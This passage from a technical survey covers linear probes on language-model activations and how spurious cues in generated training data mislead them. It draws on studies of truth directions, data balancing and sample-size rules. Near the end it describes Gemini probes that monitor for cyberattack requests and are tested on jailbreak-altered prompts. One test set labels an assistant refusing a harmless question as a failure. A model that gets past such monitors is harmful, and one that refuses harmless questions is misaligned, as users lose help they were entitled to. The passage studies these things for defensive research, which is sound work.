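Suppose that analysing shifts activations by (1, 1.5) at school and by (1, −1.5) in a kitchen. A probe trained only on school passages has the direction (1, 1.5). In a kitchen, analysing then changes the score by 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe scores passages with analysing lower than passages without it. Training on equal numbers of passages from both settings gives the direction (1, 0), and analysing then raises the score by 1 in both. But if analysing shifts activations by (−0.2, 2) in a hospital, it lowers this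 probe's score by 0.2 there, because no training passage was set in a hospital. Training on more contexts makes such a failure less likely but cannot rule it out.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this pattern in how language models represent truth. In their model, the activation for a statement is approximately

topic average + *t* · *g* + *t* · *p* · *q*,

where *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for those with a "not". The vector *g* is a general truth direction, while the effect of *q* reverses when the statement is negated. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements learns *g* + *q*. On negated statements, its scores for true and false differ in proportion to |*g*|² − |*q*|². The probe therefore stops working if the two vectors are equally long, and ranks statements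 in reverse if *q* is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *q*. On topics left out of training, Bürger and colleagues found that *g* separated true from false well for both kinds of statement. The AUROC for *q* was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest another explanation for such reversals, in which the model also represents how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so a strong association accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" and falsehood in "Paris is not in France". They found that the probability a language model gave to statements about where cities are had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, and −0.63 when the statements were negated. A separate cue whose link to the label reverses has the same effect on the average as a concept that changes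 with context. Mixing affirmative and negated statements helps in both cases, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

Things other than context can also change a concept's direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed how well probes worked on other data. Chulo and Joshi added the same suffix to every passage, so their probes never trained on activations from any other prompt.

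It is not known whether cognitive actions vary in this way. Chulo and Joshi report scores for each action but not for each context, so a probe could fail in a few of the twenty contexts and still have a good average score. They also sampled each context with equal probability, so passages about work make up only about 5% of the average. If people will mainly use a probe on text about work, sampling that context more often for all actions would suit this use better and still meet the independence condition.

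### Random draws and exact balance

Random draws balance the contexts only on average. If Chulo and Joshi's contexts were equally likely, each would contain an average of 35 of the 700 passages for an action, with a standard deviation of √(700 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 5.8. Each context's share would therefore typically be within a percentage point of 5%. The shares would vary much less for negatives, because there are 44 times as many.

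An imbalance of this size has little effect. In the two-axis example, academic text without analysis would typically score within 0.1 of zero, compared with 7.2 for linked contexts. A real probe has twenty contexts, whose imbalances add up. If each context shifts activations by 3 in its own direction, their combined contribution typically has a length of about 0.11, compared with 1 for the action.

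Small data sets are more vulnerable. With 40 positives and 40 negatives, the combined contribution is about 0.65, more than half the length of the action. Each of the twenty contexts has a 13% chance of not occurring among the positives, so two or three will typically be missing.

Exact balancing removes this source of error. A researcher can request exactly 35 passages for each action in each context, which takes no more passages than drawing contexts at random. Balancing several properties at once is harder. Twenty contexts, five moods and four kinds of narrator make 400 combinations, and the 700 passages for each action don't divide evenly among them. The researcher can still balance each property separately and combine the properties at random. Reducing the noise from other differences between passages still requires more passages.

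Researchers who already have unbalanced data can weight it instead. Puli and colleagues weight each example by the overall probability of its label divided by the probability of that label given the irrelevant property. With 700 positives, 700 negatives and the academic link from the worked example, academic positives get a weight of 0.56 and kitchen positives a weight of 5, so each setting accounts for half of the positives' total weight. But because only 70 positives are set in kitchens, the weighted averages are about as precise as those from 250 equally weighted passages. If no positives were set in kitchens, weighting could not help.

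Pairing examples controls even for properties that the researcher hasn't listed, because everything the two passages in a pair share cancels in the mean difference. For *reconsidering*, a pair might be two passages about the same cook and the same recipe, where the cook has second thoughts in only one. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) trained probes for the gender and number of nouns on data that included altered versions of the sentences, which made the probes less susceptible to spurious correlations.

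### Requested contexts and written contexts

In a clinical trial, random assignment balances even unmeasured traits, because patients have those traits before researchers assign a treatment. A generator, by contrast, writes a passage after receiving both the requested action and the requested context, so anything in the finished text can depend on both, even though the two requests are independent of each other.

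The misleading cue may remain if the generator does not keep to the requested context. Asked for *analysing* in the context of exercise, it might write about a student who studies running times for a statistics course. Suppose that 5% of requests specify an academic setting, and that the generator moves 20% of analysing passages into one but only 5% of the others. About 24% of analysing passages and 10% of the rest will then have an academic setting. This gap of 14 points is above the break-even point of 11 in the worked example, so the classifier will again score academic text without analysis above analysis in a kitchen. These rates are invented, but Chulo and Joshi do not report checking the real ones.

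Discarding mislabelled passages can also undo the balance. If many of the discarded passages for *suspending judgment* are about exercise, too few of the remaining ones will be, and the absence of that topic becomes a cue for the action. Replacing each discarded passage with a new one for the same action and context avoids this.

Even when the generator keeps to the context, it may add other properties along with the action, such as a calm tone in passages about analysing. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right way to make a classifier insensitive to an irrelevant property depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. The label causes the text in generated data, where the generator writes each passage in response to a requested action, but the text causes the label when someone reads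 an existing document and decides whether it shows analysing. A request for analysing can therefore produce a calm tone that gives a reader no reason to label the passage as analysing.

In the formula for the probe, such a tone is part of *a*, the vector containing everything that accompanies the requested action on average across contexts, including the mental operation itself, its usual vocabulary and the generator's habits when writing about it. Balancing the contexts more precisely cannot separate these. A researcher can at least check the contexts by having someone label the setting of each finished passage without seeing the request, then comparing how often each setting appears for each action. Tone, vocabulary and any other suspected cue would each need a separate check.

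## Controlled tests of which cue a classifier learns

The worked examples above rely on the assumption that an academic setting shifts activations three times as far as analysing does. To find out which of two real cues is stronger, researchers train a classifier on examples where both cues predict the label perfectly, then test it on examples where the cues disagree.

### Language against code

Researchers used this design with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of ordinary prose, adjusting the model's weights instead of training a probe on its activations. A classifier can do this task perfectly by detecting either the language or the code. On Spanish prose and English passages containing code, where the two cues point to different labels, the model sorted the passages by language.

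The researchers repeated the test with 37 features, including formal style, emotional tone, first-person narration, lying and a planted nonsense word. These made 663 usable pairs, each of which could be combined in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), giving 1,326 tests. The topics for both classes came from the same pool, so topic could not predict the label. They compared fine-tuning with two linear probes. One probe used the average activation over the passage, and the other the activation at the last token of a prompt asking which category the passage belonged to.

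The researchers measured the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which for a logistic probe is the score *s*. Suppose the probe gives Spanish prose log-odds of 4 in favour of the label that goes with Spanish, and English code log-odds of 6 in favour of the label that goes with English. Language then beats code by a margin of 5, the average of the two. The researchers gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths matched the measured margin as closely as possible, similar to how chess ratings work. If language beats code by 5 and code beats lying by 3, language should beat lying by about 8.

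Strengths calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted a pair's winner 96.5% of the time with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A probe trained on lies that all share a conspicuous style will therefore probably detect the style rather than the lying. For probes, the ranking was almost the same in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

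None of the 37 features is a cognitive action. The closest is probably whether a passage argues for a position. This feature was weak in the early and late layers but among the strongest in the middle ones. Language was weakest in the middle layers. If cognitive actions follow the same pattern as arguing for a position, a probe on a middle layer is less likely to learn a superficial cue instead of the action.

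These results are preliminary. AI agents wrote and ran most of the code, and the researchers checked only parts of it. The lead researcher thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### Why the larger shift wins

The mean-difference probe from the previous section explains most of the ranking. Suppose that every positive passage has both the action, which shifts activations by *a*, and the misleading cue, which shifts them by *b*, while the negatives have neither. The direction of the probe is then *a* + *b*. A passage with only the action scores |*a*|² + *a*·*b*, and a passage with only the cue scores |*b*|² + *a*·*b*. The shared term cancels when we subtract, which leaves

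|*a*|² − |*b*|².

The probe therefore follows whichever property shifts activations further, even if the two shifts overlap. If the action's shift has length 1 and the other property's has length 3, the action scores 8 lower, which is the difference between the squared lengths. The measured shifts predicted cue strengths well for probes but less well for fine-tuned models, which also picked up planted words and symbols that hardly changed the average activation.

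Exaggerating the intended feature did little to change which feature a probe learned. When the researchers exaggerated the losing feature, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie, the average result moved by only 0.22, and the winner changed in one of 663 pairs. Chulo and Joshi told their generator to focus on the cognitive action, but this result suggests that such an instruction would not protect a probe from a strong misleading cue.

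Naming the intended feature in an instruction before the passage usually helped fine-tuned models, but it barely affected the probe that averaged over the passage. We can't tell from this whether Chulo and Joshi's suffix helps, since it comes after the passage and their probes read the last token.

### Weakening the link

The researchers then added examples that break the link between the two features. One method was to add a third combination to the training data. In the earlier example, the classifier would train on academic passages with analysing, kitchen passages without it, and academic passages without it, and then be tested on analysing in a kitchen. For nearly every pair of features, this shifted the classifier towards the intended one, typically by 10 to 20 units of log-odds, and the classifier got the missing combination right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the misleading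 feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 units, and most failures involved features such as lying.

If half of the negatives are academic, the mean-difference probe's direction changes from (1, 3) to (1, 1.5). An academic passage without analysis still scores 4.5, while a passage about analysing in a kitchen scores 1. Random contexts avoid this by balancing the settings between positives and negatives.

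With fewer counterexamples, the researchers found that their number mattered rather than their share of the training data. This is surprising because the direction of a mean-difference probe depends only on shares. The simple formula is therefore more useful for predicting which cue dominates than for predicting how many counterexamples a trained classifier needs.

A single strength for each feature also does not always predict which one a model learns. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. Such reversals were rare with probes. When training linked six features at once, the rankings for probes and fine-tuning agreed less closely than they had for pairs. Real training data may contain many linked features, so the results for pairs may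 not carry over exactly.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

Grammar can also become a misleading cue, for example if a generator writes most of its *reconsidering* passages in the form "I was about to do one thing, but then I did another". In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly language models come to depend on such patterns. Their models complete facts instead of classifying passages, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

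They took pairs of names from a database based on Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, one sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then tested them with the usual pattern for each kind of fact and with a pattern from another kind. The table gives the share of correct answers with the usual pattern, followed by the share with the other pattern, for the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

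| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

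Replacing words with synonyms or even antonyms barely changed accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same, but switching to another pattern roughly halved it. The models had not simply memorised which names go together, because then they would have done well with either pattern. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but the largest did no better than the smallest when the training wording came from another kind of fact.

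Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models rely on grammar, but the models also failed on sentences with the same grammar and random words, so they evidently needed recognisable wording as well. Some of the drop may also come from the vague sentences. If a sentence says only that Paris has an established relationship with something, the pattern is the main clue that the answer should be a country. Using that clue was reasonable on the training data, though it made the models unreliable elsewhere.

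They also looked for the same problem in OLMo-2-7B after its ordinary training. When they asked it to judge the sentiment of tweets, with the original instructions reworded using synonyms, accuracy was 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with others. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of this gap would appear even without any link between grammar and subject.

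The experiment suggests that replacing words may not be enough in a data set of cognitive actions. A researcher could forbid the word "reconsider" and vary the context, but still leave one sentence pattern that identifies the action. Shaib and colleagues recommend using varied sentence patterns within each subject. For cognitive actions, this would mean writing each action in several patterns and using the same patterns for the other actions. The matched pairs in *What are They Thinking?* come close to this, with a new sentence template for each pair.

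### Changing one property of a natural sentence

An older method tests for misleading cues without having to identify them first. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* took Spanish sentences from existing collections and used a program to change a noun's gender or number, along with any articles and adjectives that agree with it. For example, the program turned a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies into one about a man doing so. The new sentence is odd but grammatical, and it no longer has the usual link between gender and the rest of the sentence.

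The probes used activations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three early language models. On the original sentences, the probes identified gender and number almost perfectly from the noun's own activation. They also identified gender with more than 90% accuracy from a single activation representing the whole sentence, but this accuracy fell to around 60% when the test set included the altered sentences. The probes had apparently relied on differences in what was written about men and women.

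Adding altered sentences to the training data improved accuracy considerably but left a large gap. This suggests that the whole-sentence activation contained less usable information about gender than the first scores implied. A lower score after such training can therefore be a more accurate measure of that information than the original score. The cognitive-action probes resemble the whole-sentence probes more than the noun probes, because they also read a single activation that has to summarise a passage.

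But the drop to 60% probably overstates the problem. About four-fifths of the nouns in the training and development data were masculine, so a probe that always answered "masculine" would be right about 80% of the time on similar sentences but only 50% of the time once every sentence had a counterpart of the other gender. The program also made mistakes when altering sentences, and a native speaker judged 73 of 100 altered sentences to be correct.

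Altering sentences in this way can reveal that a probe relies on something other than the target, but it does not identify what. Tests with two competing cues show which cue a classifier learns, but a researcher has to choose both cues beforehand. Neither method identifies the misleading cues in an ordinary data set, so researchers also have to examine the text that generators produce.

### Plain and randomised prompts

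*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of prompt for generating training data with ChatGPT. Plain prompts were requests for a text on a given topic, such as a news article about the federal budget. Randomised prompts also included randomly chosen attributes, such as the location, length and writing style.

With plain prompts, about 68% of the news articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa, according to a classifier trained to recognise location. Location also depended on the topic. Articles about tennis were set in Oceania more often than in North America, while the reverse was true of real *New York Times* articles about tennis. The generator had produced an unprompted link between context and label, like the one between analysing and universities. Randomised prompts made the locations fairly even. In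 a sample of 100 articles, 96% had the location that the prompt specified, so ChatGPT mostly followed its instructions. Location is an easy instruction to follow, though, and this result does not establish how well Gemma-3-4B followed Chulo and Joshi's contexts.

Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the generated texts and tested them on real ones. Fine-tuned classifiers were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate when their training texts came from randomised prompts. Yu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the fixed outputs of four text encoders, which is closer to probing. The table gives the average accuracy of these classifiers.

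| Real texts used for testing | Trained on plain prompts | Trained on randomised prompts | Trained on real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 77% | 80% | 76% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 59% | 74% |
| Reddit posts | 54% | 61% | 72% |
| StackExchange questions | 33% | 35% | 45% |

Randomisation helped on all four, but real texts were still much better on three of them. Raising the generator's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, did not have the same effect. With plain prompts, it improved a fine-tuned news classifier's accuracy by less than one point.

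The improvement may come from removing misleading cues, but varied prompts also cover more of what real texts contain, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Some attributes depended on the label, because each news topic had its own list of subtopics. This is harmless when the label is the topic, but giving each cognitive action its own list of subtopics would bring back the link between action and context.

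The generated texts were still less varied than real ones. The news articles from randomised prompts contained about 21,400 different words, compared with 20,600 for plain prompts and 70,800 for real articles. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also reports that data from attribute-based prompts were less diverse than real data. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) describes an alternative method that recombines and alters the attributes of a small set of real examples.

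### Topic or style

Chulo and Joshi varied the context but asked for everyday first-person language throughout. A more recent experiment suggests that varying the style may matter more. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise what a user wants from a chatbot, such as to change a booking. These requests are closer to cognitive actions than news topics are, because people can make the same request about many different things.

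GPT-4.1-mini generated 1,000 conversations for each kind of prompt. Topic attributes included the destination and the number of travellers. Style attributes described how the user wrote, for example in slang, blunt commands or a few keywords. The table gives accuracy on two sets of human-written conversations, one from a real travel service and one from a public data set.

| Classifier and test set | No attributes | Topics only | Styles only | Both |
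|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, travel service | 66.0% | 71.5% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, public data | 74.8% | 76.6% | 78.1% | 77.4% |
| DistilRoBERTa, travel service | 63.4% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 67.1% |
| DistilRoBERTa, public data | 79.5% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 78.5% |

Varying the style helped in every case. Varying only the topic helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model, less accurate. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues note that their topic attributes mostly changed names and numbers, which may be why they helped so little. Moving a passage from a kitchen to a bank changes far more of the text, so random contexts could be more useful than these topics. The experiment used only one generator and one task.

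In a further test, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues kept the generated training data for two kinds of request and replaced the data for the other kinds with the same amount of human-written data. The average F1 for those two kinds fell from 0.84 to 0.38. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise the generator's style, which now distinguished those two kinds from the others.

This problem does not arise in Chulo and Joshi's data, because Gemma wrote every passage. It could arise if somebody added human-written weather reports and bus timetables as negative examples, which contain no cognitive action. Every positive would then come from Gemma, while many negatives would not, and a probe could partly rely on that difference. Having Gemma write the additional negatives would avoid this cue.

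## Experiments that add more kinds of training example

Random attributes vary the examples within one kind of text, such as news articles or requests to a chatbot. Researchers can also add new kinds of text to the training data, then test the classifier on a kind left out of training. The most informative of these experiments use probes for truth, high-stakes situations, harmful replies, instruction-following and cyberattacks. None of them tests probes for cognitive actions, so the results apply to such probes only by analogy.

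### Truth probes trained on one data set or many

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a linear probe can recognise correct answers in tasks absent from its training data. Most of the experiments used LLaMA2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. Each example paired a task with a correct or incorrect answer, such as a news article with an accurate or inaccurate summary. The probes read the last token's activations from selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

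The first probe was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. It classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54.4% on eight other data sets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the language model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on those eight. Most of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA led to a similar drop, from 79.5% to 56.5%, so the simplicity of a linear probe was not the cause.

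Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 data sets and grouped them into 17 tasks. They trained on 14 tasks (41 data sets) and tested on the other three: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. These three contain the same eight data sets as before. The table gives the average test accuracy of a logistic regression probe and a mean-difference probe.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
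|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 data sets from the 14 training tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other data sets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All 49 data sets, including the one tested | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on other tasks produced most of the improvement for the mean-difference probe. The logistic regression probe gained another eight points when its training data included examples from the data set it was tested on. Some of that gain probably comes from features specific to each data set, which an optimiser can use more fully than a difference of averages can.

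The number of examples mattered much less than the number of data sets. A probe trained on 10 examples from each of 41 data sets, 410 in total, did about as well as one trained on 800 from each, and far better than the TruthfulQA probe. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks.

The mean-difference probe reached 77.1% on unseen tasks with Mistral-7B and 73.9% with the larger LLaMA2-13b-chat. Asking LLaMA2-13b-chat directly worked almost as well, at 72.7%.

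GPT-4's writing style cannot explain most of the improvement. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several data sets, including four of the eight test sets, while the correct answers came from the original data, so a probe could detect GPT-4's writing instead of falsehood. But the mean-difference probe averaged 69.4% on those four test sets and 71.5% on the four that came with their own wrong answers.

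The unseen tasks were also not completely new, because two of the training data sets are versions of two of the test sets, with the short answers rewritten as full sentences. At 70% accuracy, the probe still misclassifies three answers in ten. Liu and colleagues present their results as support for a single direction that represents truth in every task, but the results are also compatible with several partly overlapping directions.

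### How many examples each concept needs

Ten examples per data set were nearly enough for truth, but other concepts may need more. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three concepts, using generated conversations between a user and an AI assistant. The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026. The three concepts are:

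- high stakes: a lot could go wrong in the situation under discussion
- harmfulness: the assistant's reply could harm a person
- instruction-following: the reply does what the user asked

The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations, and each set covers a different kind. The four for high stakes are chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, and requests to software tools. The four for harmfulness include interpersonal dilemmas and decisions by an AI system in an institution. The six for instruction-following each contain a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating the answer to an earlier question.

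In all six instruction sets and three of the harmfulness sets, each positive example has a matching negative with the same user message and a different reply. A probe that detected only the topic of the user's message would therefore score 0.5 on these sets. The high-stakes sets lack this safeguard because their label describes the situation itself.

Four language models wrote the training conversations: Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each wrote 600 conversations per concept from a general prompt and another 600 from a detailed one. The general prompt included a definition of the concept, one example and an instruction to write diverse conversations. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets and instructed the model to write each kind in turn.

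Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for each size. The main experiments used activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, a larger relative of the model that Chulo and Joshi studied. Checkervarty's probes score every token and take a weighted average of the scores, whereas the cognitive-action probes use only the last token. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the test sets and the four generators.

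| Concept | General prompt, 80 examples | General prompt, 590 | Detailed prompt, 80 | Detailed prompt, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Describing the kinds of conversation in the prompt made almost no difference for harmfulness, helped somewhat for high stakes and helped most for instruction-following. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the detailed prompt also made the training data more like the test data. Probes trained on the test distributions reached about 0.98 for each concept, so the remaining gap comes from the generated text rather than from a limit on what a linear probe can detect.

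To compare how quickly the probes learned, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC after training on *n* examples:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*)).

*L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. When *n* equals *m*, the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half its total gain, so *m* is the half-gain size. If a probe starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9, *m* is the number of examples at which it reaches 0.7.

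The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high stakes, 22 for harmfulness and 164 for instruction-following. If *k* = 1, a probe needs nine times the half-gain size to make 90% of its gain, which would be about 200 examples for high stakes and harmfulness and about 1,500 for instruction-following.

The test set explained 42–45% of the variation in the half-gain size on a logarithmic scale, mostly because of the concept it belongs to. The generator, the prompt and the model under study together explained less than 10%. Individual estimates of the half-gain size are imprecise, because the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rise at all. The difference between the concepts is better supported. Instruction-following also needed the most data on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, while probes on Llama-3.2-1B hardly learned it.

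### Whether one kind of example covers the others

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because learning one kind does not help with the rest. Checkervarty used a coverage test to separate these explanations. For each test set, it compared probes trained on three selections from the same generated data: only conversations of the matching kind, the whole mixture, and the mixture without the matching kind. Checkervarty also trained a probe on one kind and scored it on generated conversations of the other kinds. The table gives the medians.

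| Measurement on generated conversations | High stakes | Harmfulness | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

For every concept, a probe needs only a few examples to learn any single kind. For high stakes, the mixture is about as useful as the same number of matching examples, because a probe trained on medical reports can also classify tool requests. For instruction-following, most of the mixture helps little with any particular failure. Checkervarty calculates that this lack of coverage accounts for 79%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts.

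Instruction-following also has six kinds of training example, where the others have four. If no kind helped with any other, its mixture would need only 1.5 times as much data, because one example in six would be useful instead of one in four. The measured difference is much larger. High stakes has as many kinds as harmfulness, but the half-gain size of its mixture is less than half that of the harmfulness mixture.

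The high-stakes probe may detect a general concept of risk, or it may detect words about illness, danger and death that occur in several kinds of text. The experiment does not establish which. The second possibility matters for cognitive actions because a probe that detects the word "reconsider" would also transfer very well between examples set in kitchens and examples set in banks.

Checkervarty compared the shifts *a*(*c*), the average changes in activations that go with the concept in each kind of example. The shifts for different kinds were close to perpendicular, to about the same degree for all three concepts. Even so, the direction from one kind separated the generated positives and negatives of another kind, with an AUROC of 0.95 for high stakes, 0.85 for harmfulness and 0.82 for instruction-following.

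A probe can transfer between two kinds of text even if the concept shifts activations in quite different directions in each. Suppose both shifts have size 10, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that uses the first kind's direction then separates the second kind's positives and negatives by 10 × 0.2 = 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The angle between the directions is therefore a poor guide to transfer unless we also know the sizes of the shifts and the noise.

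Checkervarty repeated the coverage test on conversations from the same sources as the test sets. The preprint calls these real samples, though some contain template refusals or text altered by a language model. The three concepts ranked in the same order as before, but transfer was weaker. A probe trained on one kind scored 0.87 on the others for high stakes, 0.75 for harmfulness and 0.59 for instruction-following. In this test, coverage accounted for 66% of the gap in half-gain size.

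### A rule for estimating the amount of data

Checkervarty also proposes a rule that researchers can apply before they have any real conversations. Let *R* be the half-gain size for the whole mixture divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. If the kinds are interchangeable, *R* is 1. If there are *K* equally common kinds and none helps with any other, only one example in *K* is useful, so *R* is *K*.

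Let *T* be the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. It should be 1 when the kinds are interchangeable and 0.5 when they have nothing in common. The rule is the straight line between these two cases:

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*).

For instruction-following, *K* is 6 and *T* is 0.80 on generated conversations. The rule gives *R* = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, about half the measured median of 6.3. On the real samples, *T* is 0.59 and the rule gives *R* = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7.

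Multiplying *R* by the half-gain size for a single kind of example gives an estimate of the mixture's half-gain size. For real samples, the estimate is 17 × 5.1, or about 87 examples, and the measured median is 75. For generated samples, the estimate is 11 × 3.0, or 33 examples, which is less than a third of the measured median of 117. Part of that error arises because the medians come from different sets of curves, whose half-gain sizes vary widely.

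For individual test sets, the rule's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured *R* in 12 of 14 cases with real samples and 8 of 13 with generated ones, and within a factor of three in 13 of 14 and 10 of 13. The rule cannot predict a value above *K*, but the measured *R* was about 32 for one kind of instruction failure, repeating an answer from earlier in a conversation. The other kinds must have made the probe's performance on this failure worse, rather than merely failing to improve it.

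The rule is therefore more useful for ranking concepts than for setting an exact budget. It also works least well with generated data, the only data a researcher would have in the situation the rule is meant for. This is probably because conversations from one generator resemble each other more than real conversations do, so transfer between them looks too good.

Results from the high-stakes probes support this explanation. After training on one kind of generated example, the probes scored 0.98 on the other generated kinds but only 0.80 on the test conversations. A cognitive-action probe could likewise do very well on held-out contexts if Gemma also wrote those passages, but do worse on text by other authors.

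### A probe that got worse with more data

One of the instruction probes got worse as its training set grew past 80 examples. It was trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from the general prompt. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 with 10 examples to 0.778 with 80, then fell at every larger size, reaching 0.712 with 590. The probes for the other three generators improved by 0.09 to 0.20 over the same range, though they started from much lower scores.

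The probe may have learned patterns specific to Llama's writing. If the prompt doesn't specify the kind of failure, Llama could write the same few failures repeatedly, or end its obedient replies in a recognisable way. A probe trained on 80 examples may learn only the broadest difference between good and bad replies, whereas 590 examples are enough for it to learn finer patterns that separate Llama's positives from its negatives but are absent from the test conversations.

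More data would not make a mean-difference probe rely more on a habit, but Checkervarty trained the probes with an optimiser, and adding data can change how much such probes rely on each feature.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the detailed prompt. When Llama generated the training data from that prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.803 with 80 examples to 0.879 with 590. Neither Llama's prose in general nor the size of the training set can therefore fully explain the decline. It depends on what Llama writes when the prompt does not specify the kinds of example.

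Two other experiments don't support this explanation. In the first, Checkervarty combined 50 general-prompt conversations from each of the four generators, which should dilute the habits of any one of them. For instruction-following, the combined data did worse than Llama's 50 conversations alone on four of the six test sets. But the other generators' conversations were much less useful at these sizes, which could also explain why adding them did harm. For high stakes, combining conversations in the same way raised the average from 0.838 to 0.939.

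In the second experiment, Checkervarty removed the conversations that a simple word-counting classifier could label most easily, which made no measurable difference. However, language models had written the examples in that experiment to fool a probe, and word counts would not reveal a habit in how replies are structured.

The decline is too large to be random variation between the eight draws. But draws of 590 conversations from a set of 600 are almost identical, so they provide little evidence about how results would differ with another set from the same prompt. A researcher could use Llama to generate a second set from that prompt and test the probes on it. If the probes' scores kept rising on this set while falling on the test sets, that would be strong evidence that they were learning patterns specific to Llama's writing.

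All of these probes also benefited somewhat from realistic data, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking scores on separate conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A researcher without such conversations might see a larger decline, or fail to notice it at all.

### Longer inputs and the design of the probe

Training on more kinds of example cannot help if the probe's design prevents it from using what it has learned. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed probes that Google has since deployed in its products.

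The training data included short attack requests, short harmless requests, questions that sound like attacks but have a legitimate purpose, and conversations that become malicious over several turns. Kramár and colleagues kept four kinds for testing only:

- harmless prompts of great length, most of which is computer code
- attack requests inside similarly long prompts
- attack requests altered with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards
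- attack requests that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story

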